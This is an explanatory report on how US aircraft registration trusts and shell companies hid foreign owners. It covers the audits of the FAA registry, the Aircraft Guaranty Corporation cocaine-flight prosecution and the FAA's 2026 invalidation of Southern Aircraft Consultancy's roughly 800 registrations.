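Business aviation groups object to treating trusts as suspicious. The NBAA (2014) says that owners use noncitizen trusts for "a variety of legitimate purposes". A lender to a foreign owner may want the aircraft inspected and maintained under FAA rules, which a trust makes possible. A publicly traded American company may also need a trust, because it could "flip back and forth" between passing and failing the citizenship test as its shares change hands. With a trust, the aircraft's registration does not depend on who owns those shares.

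Other reasons apply to companies as well as trusts:

- **Leasing:** one party can hold title while another operates the aircraft and pays for its use.
- **Liability:** an LLC protects its members from some of its debts. Federal law also makes an owner or lessor liable for injury or damage on the ground only if it has actual possession or control of the aircraft.
- **Tax:** an LLC may have some of the tax advantages of a partnership, and owners use these structures more generally to manage their assets and taxes.
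- **Privacy:** industry associations told GAO that they were concerned about their clients' privacy, though they were open to better technology at the FAA.

These are good reasons for the title holder and the beneficial owner to be different people, but only privacy is a reason to keep the owner's name out of the FAA's files. A lender already knows who its borrower is, and a lease works just as well if the FAA knows who is behind the lessee. Privacy matters because the public can inspect the registry's files and may see any name given to the FAA. Putting the name in a field that only officials could read would address much of that concern.

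### The 2013 audit

The FAA began reviewing its policy on noncitizen trusts in 2011, after trustees repeatedly failed to provide information about how their aircraft were operated and maintained. The agency had trouble answering foreign authorities' questions about accidents and other incidents involving these aircraft.

The Transportation Department inspector general's report *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety* (2013) tested a random sample of 68 of 10,292 registrations against five registration requirements. It found 37 incomplete, or 54 percent, which implies about 5,600 aircraft in the whole group. Because the sample was small, the true number could plausibly be between about 4,600 and 6,600. The missing information included the identity of the trusts' owners and the aircraft's operators.

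The sample behind the 54 percent figure may have included aircraft in trusts for Americans. The audit applies the figure to aircraft in trusts for non-US citizens, but a follow-up memo from the same office calls the 10,292 simply "aircraft trust registrations". That number is close to the 11,364 trusts of all kinds that the FAA had in 2019, and about three times GAO's estimate for noncitizen trusts in 2018. The memo also says that FAA rules did not require trustees to identify trustors, beneficiaries or operators to register an aircraft. Some of the "incomplete" records may therefore have met the rules and still lacked what an investigator would need.

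### The FAA's answer

The FAA published its policy clarification on 18 June 2013, nine days before the audit came out. It said that a trustee has the same duties as any other owner and cannot pass them to someone else by contract. When the FAA asks, the trustee should normally be able to provide within two business days:

- the identity of the person who normally operates the aircraft or manages its operations;
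- where that person lives or has a main place of business;
- where the maintenance and other records are;
- where the aircraft is normally based.

Trustees have five business days to answer more detailed questions. The FAA described both periods as guidelines and said it would not automatically penalise a trustee who took longer.

The beneficial owner is not on the list. In the Lisbon example, the trustee would probably name the hotel owner, because he operates the jet. If he had hired a management company to operate it, the trustee could satisfy the request by naming that company. The policy was designed to help safety inspectors find the operator, not to identify whose money bought the aircraft.

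The FAA asked the inspector general to close the recommendation on trusts, saying the policy had dealt with it, but he refused. His office argued that since the FAA itself describes the registry as the place where users find the information they need to locate people and aircraft, the FAA should collect that information at registration and have it ready.

The advantage of the FAA's approach is that a trustee who answers promptly can give the operator's current name, while a name recorded at registration could be wrong within a year, as many addresses already are. But an investigator has to contact the trustee to get the name, and the trustee may warn the client. The approach also fails if the trustee does not know who the operator is.

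### What happened when the inspector general asked

The DOT Office of Inspector General tested this by asking the trustees directly, and reported the results in the follow-up memo mentioned above, *Management Advisory on Registration of Aircraft to U.S. Citizen Trustees* (2014). WFAA, a Dallas television station, later republished the memo with its investigation of one trustee, Aircraft Guaranty Corporation.

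The office chose the five trustees with the most registrations from a total of 3,587 trustees, and drew a random sample of 77 of their 5,379 aircraft. The trustees held 47 of these for non-US citizens. For 35 of the 47, or 74 percent, they could not provide the identity and location of the foreign owner. One trustee demanded a subpoena first, and the trustees that did answer took nearly two months.

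This is strong evidence against relying on requests, although trustees might answer the FAA faster than they answered an auditor, because the FAA can act against their registrations. The memo also describes the FAA's policy as requiring trustees to identify trustors within 48 hours, whereas the policy's list covers information about operators. Still, a trustee that cannot identify an aircraft's owner after two months is unlikely to do so within 48 hours.

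Knowing the trustor does not always reveal who is operating the aircraft. In January 2012 an FAA inspector looked into a complaint that someone was operating a Boeing 737 in breach of US regulations. The aircraft was registered for a foreign trustor, who had leased it to a rental service that based it in the United Arab Emirates. The inspector reached the trustor, but the trustor could not say who was flying it.

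The office also found from the trust documents that the limit on control was not working. All 47 trusts let the trustor remove the trustee, and 46 did not adequately specify the grounds for removal. In the earlier sample of 68, ten trusts were under foreign law, including Cayman Islands law, although FAA policy was to reject such trusts. Some of the agreements probably predated the 2013 clarification, but the 25 percent rule had been in the regulations since 1979. The FAA had the evidence in its own files but had no procedure for reviewing old registrations to find the ones that broke its rules.

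The totals also seem uncertain. The inspector general estimated that these five trustees alone held 3,283 aircraft for non-US citizens. Four years later, GAO estimated about 3,300 for all trustees. Either the number of noncitizen trusts had fallen sharply or the two offices counted them differently.

### The national database of company owners

For a short time, another part of the government seemed likely to collect the missing names. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, calls on its members, including the United States, to make sure officials can quickly find out who owns a company. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Ryan (2026), in *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement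 For U.S. Aircraft LLCs*, says the requirement covered many LLCs that own aircraft. They had to give each beneficial owner's name, date of birth and address.

Reporting to FinCEN would have filled a gap in the FAA's records. An investigator with access to both sets of records could have started with Lakeshore Air's name in the register and found the surgeon's details at FinCEN, even if he owned Lakeshore Air through two other LLCs. The companies would still have reported their own owners, so a dishonest one could have lied to FinCEN as easily as to the FAA. But it would have had to give both agencies the same false information, since investigators could have compared the two records.

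FinCEN narrowed the requirement with an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemptions permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. Domestic companies and US persons no longer have to report. FinCEN says it will delete information it already received if it reasonably believes the information belongs to US persons. Certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign beneficial owners.

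The exemption depends on where the company was formed, not on who owns it. If the hotel owner holds his jet through a Florida corporation with a voting trust, the corporation is domestic and does not have to report him. The remaining reporting duty would probably not cover the British Virgin Islands company in GAO's example either, unless that company had registered to do business in a US state. It may not need to register if a US trustee holds the aircraft. From the start, the act did not cover most ordinary trusts, because it applied only to entities created or registered by filing papers with a state.

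The final rule therefore makes the FAA's own unfinished rule on owner data more important. If the Treasury's database had survived in its original form, the FAA might have argued that it could look up the owners of many private companies there.

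## How drug traffickers used US-registered aircraft

Many foreign owners use the trusts and companies described in the last section for lawful reasons, but drug traffickers used them too. An N-number made a cocaine flight less likely to attract attention, and the register listed someone else as the owner. The evidence comes mostly from reporters and federal prosecutions. A jury has accepted some of it, but some has not been tested in court.

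### Why traffickers wanted an N-number

Foreign countries are less likely to inspect a US-registered aircraft for airworthiness or force it down, according to *Oklahoma City woman sentenced for federal drug trafficking, money laundering* (2024), a notice from the IRS, whose agents traced the money in the main case. Grassley's *National Security Assessment* (2024) collects similar testimony from court records. Grassley co-chaired the Senate's drug control caucus and wanted the FAA to tighten its checks, so he naturally chose cases that support his argument.

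In one hearing, an agent of Homeland Security Investigations said that foreign governments look less closely at an aircraft with a US registration number (an N-number) because it carries American sovereignty. The agent agreed that a foreign military would also be less likely to shoot it down.

A pilot who had flown drugs testified that Mexican owners use US registration to avoid Mexican taxes and because the Mexican paperwork takes far too long. He said some owners look for a trust company that asks for few documents. In his experience, those owners plan to make the aircraft "disappear", by which he meant use it for something illegal.

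In *Broken Trust*, Dallas station WFAA's account of its own investigation, a former FAA investigator says people abroad assume the Americans must have approved whatever a US-registered aircraft is doing.

This evidence is all testimony and opinion, and none of it measures whether foreign air forces stop American aircraft more or less often than others. US registration also did not always protect an aircraft, since the Venezuelan military shot down one of the US-registered aircraft in the main case.

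### What a flight cost and what it carried

At a 2023 trial in Texas, an HSI agent testified that traffickers buy aircraft near the end of their working lives for roughly $350,000 to $900,000. The agent called them "one-time-use aircraft". The aircraft fly to Mexico and later to South America, where they pick up between 200 kilograms and two tons of cocaine. They then land in Central America, where the traffickers often burn or bury them.

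Agents at the trial also gave cocaine prices for two American cities. The table uses those prices to value the smallest usual load and the load that authorities in Belize found on one jet in 2020.

| Load | Dallas, at $25,000 a kilogram | Chicago, at $35,000 a kilogram | Dallas, at $80 to $100 a gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | $5 million | $7 million | $16 million to $20 million |
| 2,310 kg | $58 million | $81 million | $185 million to $231 million |

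These are American prices, and the load is worth less on an airstrip in Guatemala than in Dallas. The traffickers also have to pay for the cocaine, the crew and the journey north. But even a $900,000 aircraft costs only 18 percent of the Dallas wholesale value of the smallest load, and less than 2 percent of the value of the Belize load. Losing the aircraft after one flight is therefore an ordinary business expense, and the threat of losing its registration is unlikely to deter anyone.

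The agent said that these aircraft usually sit in Mexico for one to six months before the drug flight, and sometimes for a year or more. Most would be wrecks before their first renewal, even under the old three-year cycle, so the FAA would have to spot a problem when the trust or company first applied.

### What reporters found in Onalaska

In 2017 the Boston Globe published "Secrets in the Sky", an investigation of the registry by Kelly Carr and Jaimi Dowdell. According to Grassley, the reporters found that Aircraft Guaranty Corporation (AGC), a trust company, had registered more than 1,000 aircraft at one address in a Texas town of 2,500 people. They also reported that the company had long-standing links to criminal figures. They concluded that the FAA worked more like a file clerk than a reliable tool for law enforcement.

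In February 2019, the station WFAA reported that two post office boxes in Onalaska, an East Texas town with no airport, had more aircraft registered to them than the whole of Seattle, San Diego or New York City.

The number looks strange, but a trustee with a thousand foreign clients will naturally have a thousand entries at its own address. The reporters learned more by comparing the register with court files and crash reports, where they found several AGC aircraft:

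- In 2008, an aircraft crashed into a house in Caracas, killing seven people. The pilot had two convictions for drug smuggling, and the company never identified the real owner.
- Two of the company's aircraft appeared in a federal drug smuggling investigation in 2012.
- In 2013, a helicopter crashed on a golf course in Mexico, killing five people. A lawyer for three of the families told WFAA that he never found out who was responsible for it.
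- In 2016, the DEA seized an aircraft in a drug and money laundering case. The real owner, a Mexican whom prosecutors did not charge, paid more than half a million dollars to get it back.

Debra Mercer-Erwin bought AGC in 2014 and moved its operations to Oklahoma City. The first three cases happened under earlier owners, so they are evidence of how the trust business worked but not of her conduct.

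She told WFAA in 2019 that the company collected its clients' passports and addresses and knew where they would keep their aircraft. She thought a criminal would find it "very difficult" to use a trust and would have no reason to hand over so much personal information. Nobody could check this from the FAA's public register. Massachusetts congressman Stephen Lynch proposed a bill that year to put the real owners' identities on file with the FAA. It stalled, and he reintroduced it in April 2023 with a requirement for a current driving licence or passport.

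### The jet that Belize seized

Mercer-Erwin was well known in the trade. She sat on the board of NAFA, the association of aircraft lenders, according to AIN (2023). She also owned Wright Brothers Aircraft Title, which held buyers' money in escrow until a sale was complete and filed AGC's papers with the FAA. Corporate Jet Investor reported in *Wright Brothers Aircraft Title owner accused of helping drug traffickers register aircraft* that people in the business ranked the company among the six most active aircraft escrow companies.

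The aircraft at the centre of the case was a Gulfstream jet with the N-number N311BD. Prosecutors said it changed hands three times on one day in December 2019. An aircraft museum sold it to a company with links to the Sinaloa Cartel, and that company sold it to Heriberto Calderon Gastelum. He then transferred it to AGC, which registered it in trust. Gastelum had a US conviction for drug trafficking, and the government had deported him. An agent testified that a Google search would have brought up his record.

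The jet flew to Mexico six days later. Sixty-seven days after that, on 27 February 2020, authorities in Belize seized it with 2,310 kilograms of cocaine on board, the largest drug seizure in the country's history.

Gastelum, the trafficker in this case, seems to have used his real name, unlike the typical hidden owner. One of the bills of sale that AGC had to send in should have been his, so the FAA probably had his name in its scanned files, although the public entry named only the trustee.

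To fly the aircraft to Mexico lawfully only six days after the sale, the buyer would probably have needed the FAA's faster registration service for owners who declare a trip abroad.

N311BD was one of several such aircraft. According to court records, AGC aircraft made four drug flights in 2020 alone. Authorities seized two with their loads, a third burned on a secret airstrip in Venezuela, and the fourth was the one the Venezuelan military shot down. The owners of a fifth aircraft let the US government keep it after investigators found that drug money had paid for it.

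### Conviction and sentence

A federal grand jury indicted Mercer-Erwin, her daughter and six other people in 2020, and marshals arrested the two women that December. Prosecutors alleged a conspiracy to break aircraft registration laws, as well as drug trafficking, money laundering, wire fraud and export violations. According to AVweb, they also said that the defendants cancelled or transferred the registrations of several aircraft after authorities found drugs on board.

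The trial began in Sherman, Texas, in April 2023 and lasted two weeks. Mercer-Erwin testified that she had vetted her clients thoroughly and had nothing to do with smuggling. Prosecutors said she had ignored warnings. About a month before the Belize seizure, another AGC jet had landed in the Guatemalan jungle with nearly two tons of cocaine. Federico Machado, an aircraft broker and co-defendant, messaged her about it. She replied that the jet was "no longer registered" and did not tell the US government about the seizure.

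The jury convicted her in May 2023 of money laundering, wire fraud and two cocaine conspiracies, one of them involving cocaine she knew was bound for the United States. None of these was a registration offence, although the indictment had included one. The verdict establishes that she knowingly joined the conspiracies, but not that every client with a suspicious background was a trafficker or that the other thousand or so aircraft in her trusts were involved in wrongdoing.

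On 20 November 2024 the judge sentenced Mercer-Erwin to 16 years in prison. AIN's *Former Bizjet Escrow Exec Sentenced in Drug Scheme* reports that she will also have five years of supervised release. Before the trial, her daughter had accepted a plea agreement for five years of probation. Neither the official notice of Mercer-Erwin's sentence nor the 2026 coverage of Machado's case mentions an appeal. El Patagónico's *La Justicia de EE.UU. declaró culpable a Fred Machado*, from August 2026, describes her as still in custody.

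### The investment fraud

Two of the convictions, for wire fraud and money laundering, involved a scheme that had little to do with cocaine. Machado asked investors to put down refundable deposits on aircraft he said he was buying. Wright Brothers was supposed to keep the deposits in escrow, but Mercer-Erwin sent the money to accounts her partners controlled. The aircraft were not for sale, and many of their owners had never heard of the deal. When a sale fell through, the partners used a new investor's deposit to repay the earlier investor.

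In the indictment, prosecutors put the total at $350 million, and WFAA later confirmed losses of at least $240 million. The jury saw a secret ledger and bank records showing that $75 million went to Machado and $4.9 million to Mercer-Erwin. Mercer-Erwin told the jury that Machado had deceived her too.

Machado fought extradition from Argentina until November 2025. He pleaded guilty before a Texas magistrate on 18 May 2026, according to Infobae's *Un Tribunal Federal de Texas declaró culpable a Fred Machado* (2026). In November 2026 he received six years in prison for conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, as La Nación's *Fred Machado fue condenado a seis años de prisión en Estados Unidos* reported. In return for his plea, prosecutors dropped the drug trafficking charge. No court has ruled on that charge, and he has always denied it. The judge will decide how much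 he must repay at a hearing in February 2027.

Better ownership data at the FAA would have done little to protect some of these investors. One deal involved a $5 million deposit on an Air India aircraft, which would normally be on India's register. The investors needed someone independent to ask the aircraft's owner whether it was for sale. Instead, they relied on an escrow company whose owner was part of the fraud.

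### The Villarrutia shell companies

Other aircraft reached traffickers through shell companies. Grassley describes a chartered jet that crashed near Monterrey, Mexico, in December 2012, killing the singer Jenni Rivera. The jet's registered owner was Starwood Management, an LLC. Christian Esquino, also known as Ed Nuñez, had signed Starwood's FAA papers as manager. He was a Mexican citizen with US convictions for falsifying aircraft logbooks and distributing cocaine. The DEA seized two other Starwood aircraft in 2012.

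About five years later, HSI began to investigate Nuñez's nephew, Carlos Villarrutia. In January 2021, an agent told a court that Villarrutia had created more than twelve shell companies to register aircraft, and that eight of those aircraft were later involved in drug incidents. The bank account of one of the companies, Ford Electric, showed several aircraft purchases and a $250,000 payment to Nuñez.

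The DEA had looked at another of the companies, TWA International, in April 2020. One of its agents said in an affidavit that Nuñez admitted by telephone that a Mexican cartel had paid him in cash for aircraft to carry drugs. According to the agent, a money launderer then moved the cash into TWA International's American accounts, and Nuñez used most of it to buy more aircraft for cartel members.

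This evidence is much weaker than a jury's verdict. In January 2021 the court was deciding whether to hold Villarrutia before trial, not whether he was guilty. The affidavit came from a civil case over a 1978 Cessna, and the admission is an agent's account of a telephone call. Grassley reports no verdict against either man in this scheme. The bank records are stronger evidence, but they do not prove why the nephew paid his uncle.

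If the allegations are true, shell companies were harder to find than AGC's trusts. Anyone who sorted the register by owner or address could see that AGC had a thousand aircraft, but a dozen companies with unrelated names look like a dozen small businesses unless somebody notices the same signature on their papers or traces their money. The common identifier that GAO asked the FAA to create would help most in cases like this, if the people behind the companies gave their real names.

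### Whether the indictment reduced drug flights

Prosecutors and Grassley argue that the case against Mercer-Erwin, a trustee, disrupted the flow of cocaine by air. They rely mainly on testimony from Jesus Daniel Romero, a retired US naval intelligence officer who had led a US anti-drug task force in Guatemala, and from an officer in the Colombian air force. Grassley and WFAA quote different figures from the Colombian officer's testimony.

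| Source of the figure | What it measures | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Romero, at the trial | Aircraft in drug flights around Guatemala | A peak of more than 120, then an obvious fall within 90 to 120 days of the indictment |
| Romero, to WFAA | Days without a drug flight | Periods of 30 to 90 days without a single aircraft |
| Colombian officer, in Grassley | Drug incidents involving aircraft | Down 64.84 percent |
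| Colombian officer, in WFAA | Jets carrying drugs in the Caribbean, 2020 to 2022 | Down 59 percent |
| Colombian officer, in WFAA | Cocaine seizures in Central America over the same period | Down 29 percent |

The 64.84 and 59 percent figures may both be right, since they seem to measure different things. The first depends on how many flights the authorities detected, so its two decimal places do not make it more reliable. Both witnesses said there was a large fall, and they were in a good position to see one.

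It is much less certain that the indictment caused the fall. Prosecutors called both men as witnesses, and a drop in flights helped the prosecution's case. The Colombian officer attributed the fall to both the indictment and better cooperation between countries. Romero measured the fall from the peak, and numbers are likely to drop after a peak anyway. The pandemic may also have changed routes during the same period.

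At about the same time, the government extended its inquiry to dozens of other trust companies, and the FAA stopped title transfers for more than four dozen AGC aircraft. An aviation finance lawyer told WFAA that trustees had become terrified of answering for what their clients did. These steps all followed from the investigation, so they may support the claim that the case as a whole had an effect, but they make it hard to attribute that effect to the indictment alone.

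A comparison group would help investigators estimate the indictment's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they counted 80 drug flights by US-registered aircraft in the year before the indictment and 24 in the year after. Flights by other aircraft, which the indictment did not directly affect, fell from 40 to 28, or by 30 percent. Total flights would have fallen by 57 percent, from 120 to 52. If US-registered flights had also fallen by 30 percent, there would have been 56 of them in the second year instead of 24. The indictment could then explain 32 of the 68 fewer flights, or a little under half of the drop.

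Even this method would mislead if traffickers had switched from US-registered aircraft to others, because the switch would raise the count for the other aircraft. Romero testified that the fall was clearest among jets and US-registered aircraft, as one would expect if the case against AGC mattered. But neither witness's published testimony includes separate counts for US-registered and other aircraft.

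The drop in flights also doesn't prove that traffickers shipped less cocaine. Seizures fell by only about half as much as jet flights did, so some of the trade may have moved to boats or roads. The Colombian officer estimated that the disruption cost traffickers $1 billion, but that figure depends on how much cocaine they failed to deliver by any route.

### How many aircraft this involved

Villarrutia's eight aircraft and AGC's four from 2020 total 12, or about one in every 24,500 aircraft on the register in 2018. The true number is certainly higher, because traffickers destroy many aircraft and investigators do not find them all. But even if all of the roughly 120 aircraft at Romero's peak had been US-registered, which is more than he claimed, they would have made up only 0.04 percent of the register.

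Checking entries at random would therefore be ineffective. An investigator who picked 1,000 aircraft from the whole register would expect to find less than one of those 120. If all 120 were among the roughly 5,600 aircraft that GAO counted in noncitizen trusts and likely shell companies, and no aircraft was in both groups, checking 1,000 of the 5,600 would find about 21, and the other 979 owners would have done nothing similar.

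Investigators found a higher rate when they looked only at AGC. An HSI agent testified that more than 100 of its aircraft had "derogatory information", meaning possible links to crime, that required in-person interviews. That is up to a tenth of the aircraft in its trusts, though such leads may prove unfounded. One possible explanation, based on the pilot's testimony, is that traffickers look for trustees who ask few questions. If so, their aircraft will be concentrated at a few companies, and the FAA could learn more by comparing trustees than by treating them all alike.

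### What the registry contributed to the investigation

The registry did not stop any of these aircraft from flying. Soldiers and police in Central and South America found most of them, sometimes at great risk. A Guatemalan colonel testified that about 150 people had fired on an officer and ten soldiers who had reached one landing site. Much of the other evidence came from outside the registry. Agents followed wire transfers through Mercer-Erwin's accounts and traced some of the cocaine to the Sinaloa Cartel by the Apple logo on its packets.

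Once an aircraft was found, investigators could trace its N-number to AGC, a US company they could question even before they knew the real owner. They could also see a pattern when aircraft in several countries had the same trustee. In April 2019 the government demanded information from Mercer-Erwin on all the aircraft that AGC's clients were operating overseas.

Accounts differ on how the investigation began. WFAA says its February 2019 report prompted it, and a prosecutor told the station that its work had been instrumental in giving the government its focus. The IRS notice instead cites trial testimony that agents had noticed irregular filings when many AGC aircraft were turning up with cocaine. Both may be true, since the government's demand came two months after the broadcast. The irregular filings may have been export filings rather than FAA filings, since two offices of the Commerce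 Department, which handles export filings, worked on the case.

The false papers also became evidence. According to prosecutors, Mercer-Erwin forged documents and gave false locations, and few if any of the seized or wrecked aircraft were where she had reported. Prosecutors would have had much less to disprove if the sales had gone unrecorded. But the FAA had many of these papers for months or years before anyone checked them, and Mercer-Erwin could keep filing new ones. After a seizure, she would transfer the aircraft to another owner using invented details, so that anyone who looked up its N-number would no longer find AGC.

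## What happens when a registration is found to be invalid

When the FAA suspects that a registration is invalid, it usually writes to the owner and offers a chance to correct the paperwork. It can also take away the certificate, and courts and police can take stronger action. In January 2026, the FAA declared all of one trustee's certificates invalid on the same day, and aircraft in many countries had to stop flying even though their owners had apparently broken no rule.

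### The available responses

GAO distinguishes administrative penalties, which an agency imposes, from civil and criminal ones, which a court imposes. Together with the letter and seizure, they give the government six main responses:

| Response | Who decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an investigation | FAA | Tells the owner about the apparent violation and lets him answer or correct it |
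| Suspension | FAA | Stops the registration for a set period, or indefinitely if the FAA cannot tell whether the owner qualifies or he will not cooperate |
| Revocation | FAA | Ends the registration of an owner who does not qualify |
| Civil penalty | A court | Imposes a fine or forfeiture for a violation that is not a crime |
| Criminal penalty | A court | Imposes prison, a fine or forfeiture |
| Seizure | Agencies such as the DEA and Homeland Security Investigations | Takes the aircraft |

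An owner whose registration is revoked loses the right to fly the aircraft but still owns it and can sell it. The FAA can revoke a registration only for a fault in the registration itself, and it says that US sanctions against an owner are not enough. Prosecutors can take people to court for false filings, as they did with the broker who forged bills of sale for 22 aircraft. Registry staff can also send warning letters or refuse to serve someone who abuses the system, but GAO found that they generally did neither.

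### How often the FAA revoked a registration

From 2010 to 2018, the FAA revoked 51 aircraft registrations and suspended one, on a register of about 300,000 aircraft. It issued 41 of the revocations in 2010 and 2011 and ten in the next seven years. More than 40 of the 52 enforcement actions were against one company, because it was not a valid corporation under state law. Fewer than a dozen were against all other owners combined.

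The low count may partly reflect the FAA's policy of letting owners correct their papers first. FAA security officials and Law Enforcement Assistance agents told GAO that most owners fix the problem once notified, so no penalty is necessary. That seems reasonable for a company with one foreign director too many on its board. But the same officials said the policy may let repeat offenders escape, including people who falsified applications for several aircraft. The agents added that such people can learn from a notice how to avoid enforcement.

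Both accounts can be true, since most owners are honest and the few who aren't may each have several aircraft. The 52 actions don't show which account matters more, because they leave out owners who corrected their papers after receiving a letter. The FAA could forgive a first false statement and punish a second, but it would have to recognise when the same person was behind two companies. When GAO did its audit, the FAA had no common identifier for this.

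The FAA was sometimes slow to remove a registration even when nobody disputed that it had ended. In a random sample of 20 registrations, GAO found one that the FAA had removed four years after it expired.

### The notice to Southern Aircraft Consultancy

Southern Aircraft Consultancy Inc. (SACI) was a trust company run from Norfolk, England. It had held title to aircraft for foreign owners and some Americans for more than 20 years. SACI's website offered a priority trust agreement for £390 plus tax, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *FAA grounds 700-plus aircraft ruling registrations invalid*.

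On 13 January 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that all of SACI's certificates were invalid because the company did not meet the citizenship requirements when it applied for them. A trustee must be a US citizen or a resident alien. The FAA gave SACI 21 days to return the certificates, but the aircraft had to stop flying at once. FLYER's *Grounded! N-registered aircraft held in trust with Southern Aircraft Consultancy* explained to British owners that the 21 days did not allow them to keep flying. The magazine's own Cessna 182 was among the aircraft affected.

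Unlike the usual letter, this decision gave no chance to correct the problem. Scott McCreary, the registry lawyer, told Corporate Jet Investor that there is no grace period if the registered owner is not a citizen or stops being one. SACI said the decision came as "a complete shock", so its clients probably had no warning either.

Counts of the affected aircraft range from over 600 to about 800. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), circulated a list of 803 taken from the FAA's public register on 14 January. A search reported in AOPA UK's *Grounding of US (N) Registered Aircraft held in trust* (2026) found 801. Corporate Jet Investor wrote that the FAA had invalidated 803 registrations but grounded "more than 700" aircraft, and noted that some might no longer be operable. ch-aviation's *FAA grounds over 600 aircraft registered to SACI trustee* gives the lowest count, with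 649 aircraft under the trust in FAA records, 641 of them flagged as invalid.

About 800 is the best figure for registrations, since two separate searches nearly agree. Fewer aircraft must have stopped flying, because three of the nine business jets that ch-aviation lists were already in storage. ch-aviation's total of 649 may cover only entries under one version of the company's name, since it calls the company "Southern Aircraft Consultancy Inc Trustee". AIN's reports also differ. *FAA Grounds 800 Aircraft Due to Invalid Registrations* (2026) included 52 turboprops, business jets and turbine helicopters in its 800, while *FAA Aircraft Grounding Places Spotlight on Trust Selection* (2026) gave the same 52 but a total of nearly 650. On either total, most of the aircraft were small ones with piston engines.

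Even the lowest count is more than twelve times the number of revocations that GAO found in nine years.

### The dispute over citizenship

SACI told its clients that it believed, based on earlier legal advice, that it met the FAA's test. It thought the FAA had decided otherwise because staff in the UK administered all the trusts, and it promised to challenge the decision.

The FAA has not said publicly which part of the test SACI failed, and NBAA (2026) calls the violations "unspecified". McCreary said the FAA tends to look harder at a trustee whose centre of administration is abroad. If SACI guessed correctly, the dispute was about whether US citizens actually controlled the company.

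Jack Gilchrist, a lawyer who worked on the re-registrations, gave AIN a different explanation. He said there was no question that SACI had once met the requirements, but that ownership had since passed down through the family, partly because of deaths. That would suggest the problem lay with the votes or the officers, although a change of owner could also affect control. His account doesn't fully fit the FAA's statement, because SACI's earliest applications would have been valid when submitted. Those registrations would have lost their effect later, and the aircraft would still have been grounded.

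Under either explanation, the FAA had accepted SACI's word. David Hernandez, a former FAA prosecutor, said that a trustee only has to file an affidavit to establish its citizenship. He also asked why the FAA had taken nearly seven years to act. In January 2019 an aircraft in a SACI trust crashed near Guernsey, killing the footballer Emiliano Sala and the pilot, David Ibbotson. British investigators found that neither the pilot nor the aircraft had the permissions needed for a commercial flight. The crash gave the FAA good reason to review SACI's file, but it doesn't prove that the FAA knew about the citizenship problem, because an illegal charter is a separate matter.

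### Why a notice could stop aircraft abroad

An aircraft without a valid registration cannot lawfully fly, and other countries enforce that rule because the Chicago Convention depends on it, so the FAA did not need to send anyone to the airfields. EASA asked its member states to make sure that affected aircraft on their territory did not operate. The Irish Aviation Authority's notice, *Grounding of N-Reg aircraft held in trust with SACI flying in Ireland* (2026), told owners not to fly until they had re-registered, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority gave the same instruction.

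Owners also faced pressure from insurers and lenders. The UK authority warned that an invalid certificate might affect owners' legally required insurance. Hernandez said that anyone who flew would have no insurance, and that the FAA's action had probably put loans on the aircraft in default. *FAA Orders Surrender of Aircraft Registration Certificates Issued to Southern Aircraft Consultancy* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised lenders to coordinate with borrowers immediately, since a grounded aircraft may be worth less as collateral. An owner with a loan and an insurance policy will therefore usually stop flying even without an official inspection.

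A trafficker who expects to lose the aircraft anyway has less to fear, and he can also evade a quick check of the register. FAA agents told GAO about "cloned" registrations, in which someone paints the N-number of a validly registered aircraft onto another. Anyone who looks up the number will find a valid entry and won't notice the mismatch unless they also compare the serial number.

The rule is also effective only where someone checks registrations. An FAA inspector who examined 16 US-registered aircraft in Panama, at the request of Panamanian authorities, found registration problems as well as maintenance faults on ten of them. One registration problem was flying on a temporary registration, which is valid only inside the United States.

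### What the grounding did to owners

SACI's clients faced the same limit on temporary papers, since all nine business jets on ch-aviation's list were outside the United States. One, based in Milan, had been parked in Mumbai since the day of the notice. Owners abroad could ask for faster processing, but their aircraft could not fly until the new documents were on board.

Suppose the hotel owner in Lisbon had chosen SACI as his trustee. SACI's failure would have grounded his jet even if he had kept it in perfect order and answered every letter. He could have done little about it without SACI, because SACI held the title. To move to another trustee, he would have needed SACI to transfer the title. To register the jet in Portugal, he would normally have needed SACI, as the registered owner, to ask the FAA to cancel the US registration first.

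Some owners described their problems in *Problems with aircraft registered with southern aircraft NReg* (2026), a forum thread started on the evening of the notice. One wrote that his aircraft was stuck at a remote airfield with no hangar, and that his insurer had told him even his cover on the ground depended on a valid certificate. These posts are unverified, but the UK authority warned about the same insurance problem.

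Channel Islands Air Search, a volunteer charity, also lost the use of its aircraft. It searches for people in trouble around Guernsey and Jersey and in nearby French and British waters. According to AVweb's *FAA Action Grounds Hundreds of N-Registered Aircraft*, the charity began to transfer its registration but at first had no date for returning to service. Bailiwick Express' *CIAS plane cleared for take off* reported that the charity was out of action for about a week and resumed service on 21 January, once the new FAA documents were on board.

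Island FM's *Channel Islands Air Search aircraft returns to service* reports that the charity had 26 call-outs in 2025. If call-outs come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the eight days after the notice was about 43 percent. The FAA's action therefore created a small safety risk to correct a fault that, according to both EASA and AOPA UK, had nothing to do with safety.

### The sale and the return to flight

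SACI offered itself for sale to Valiair, a trust company in Wyoming, and they reached an agreement within two days of the notice. Corporate Jet Investor's *Valiair to acquire Southern Aircraft Consultancy following FAA action* reports that Valiair agreed to buy all of SACI's shares and that its officers would resign. Corporate Jet Investor's *Valiair acquires Superior Air Charter* (2026) reports that the deal closed within days and that Valiair moved the operations to the United States.

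Buying the shares left SACI holding title to every aircraft, so nobody had to sign some 800 bills of sale. The surgeon could sell Lakeshore Air the same way without the FAA finding out, but here the FAA was in contact with the buyer's lawyers. SACI had hoped that a new trust company would also save its clients from re-registering, but McCreary said each aircraft still needed a new application and supporting documents.

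The FAA began processing temporary certificates on 23 January, ten days after the notice, for owners who had returned their old certificates and submitted their new paperwork (Lynch, 2026, *FAA Issuing New Registrations for Grounded SACI Aircraft*). The Channel Islands aircraft was already flying on 21 January, possibly because the charity had started its own transfer instead of waiting for the sale.

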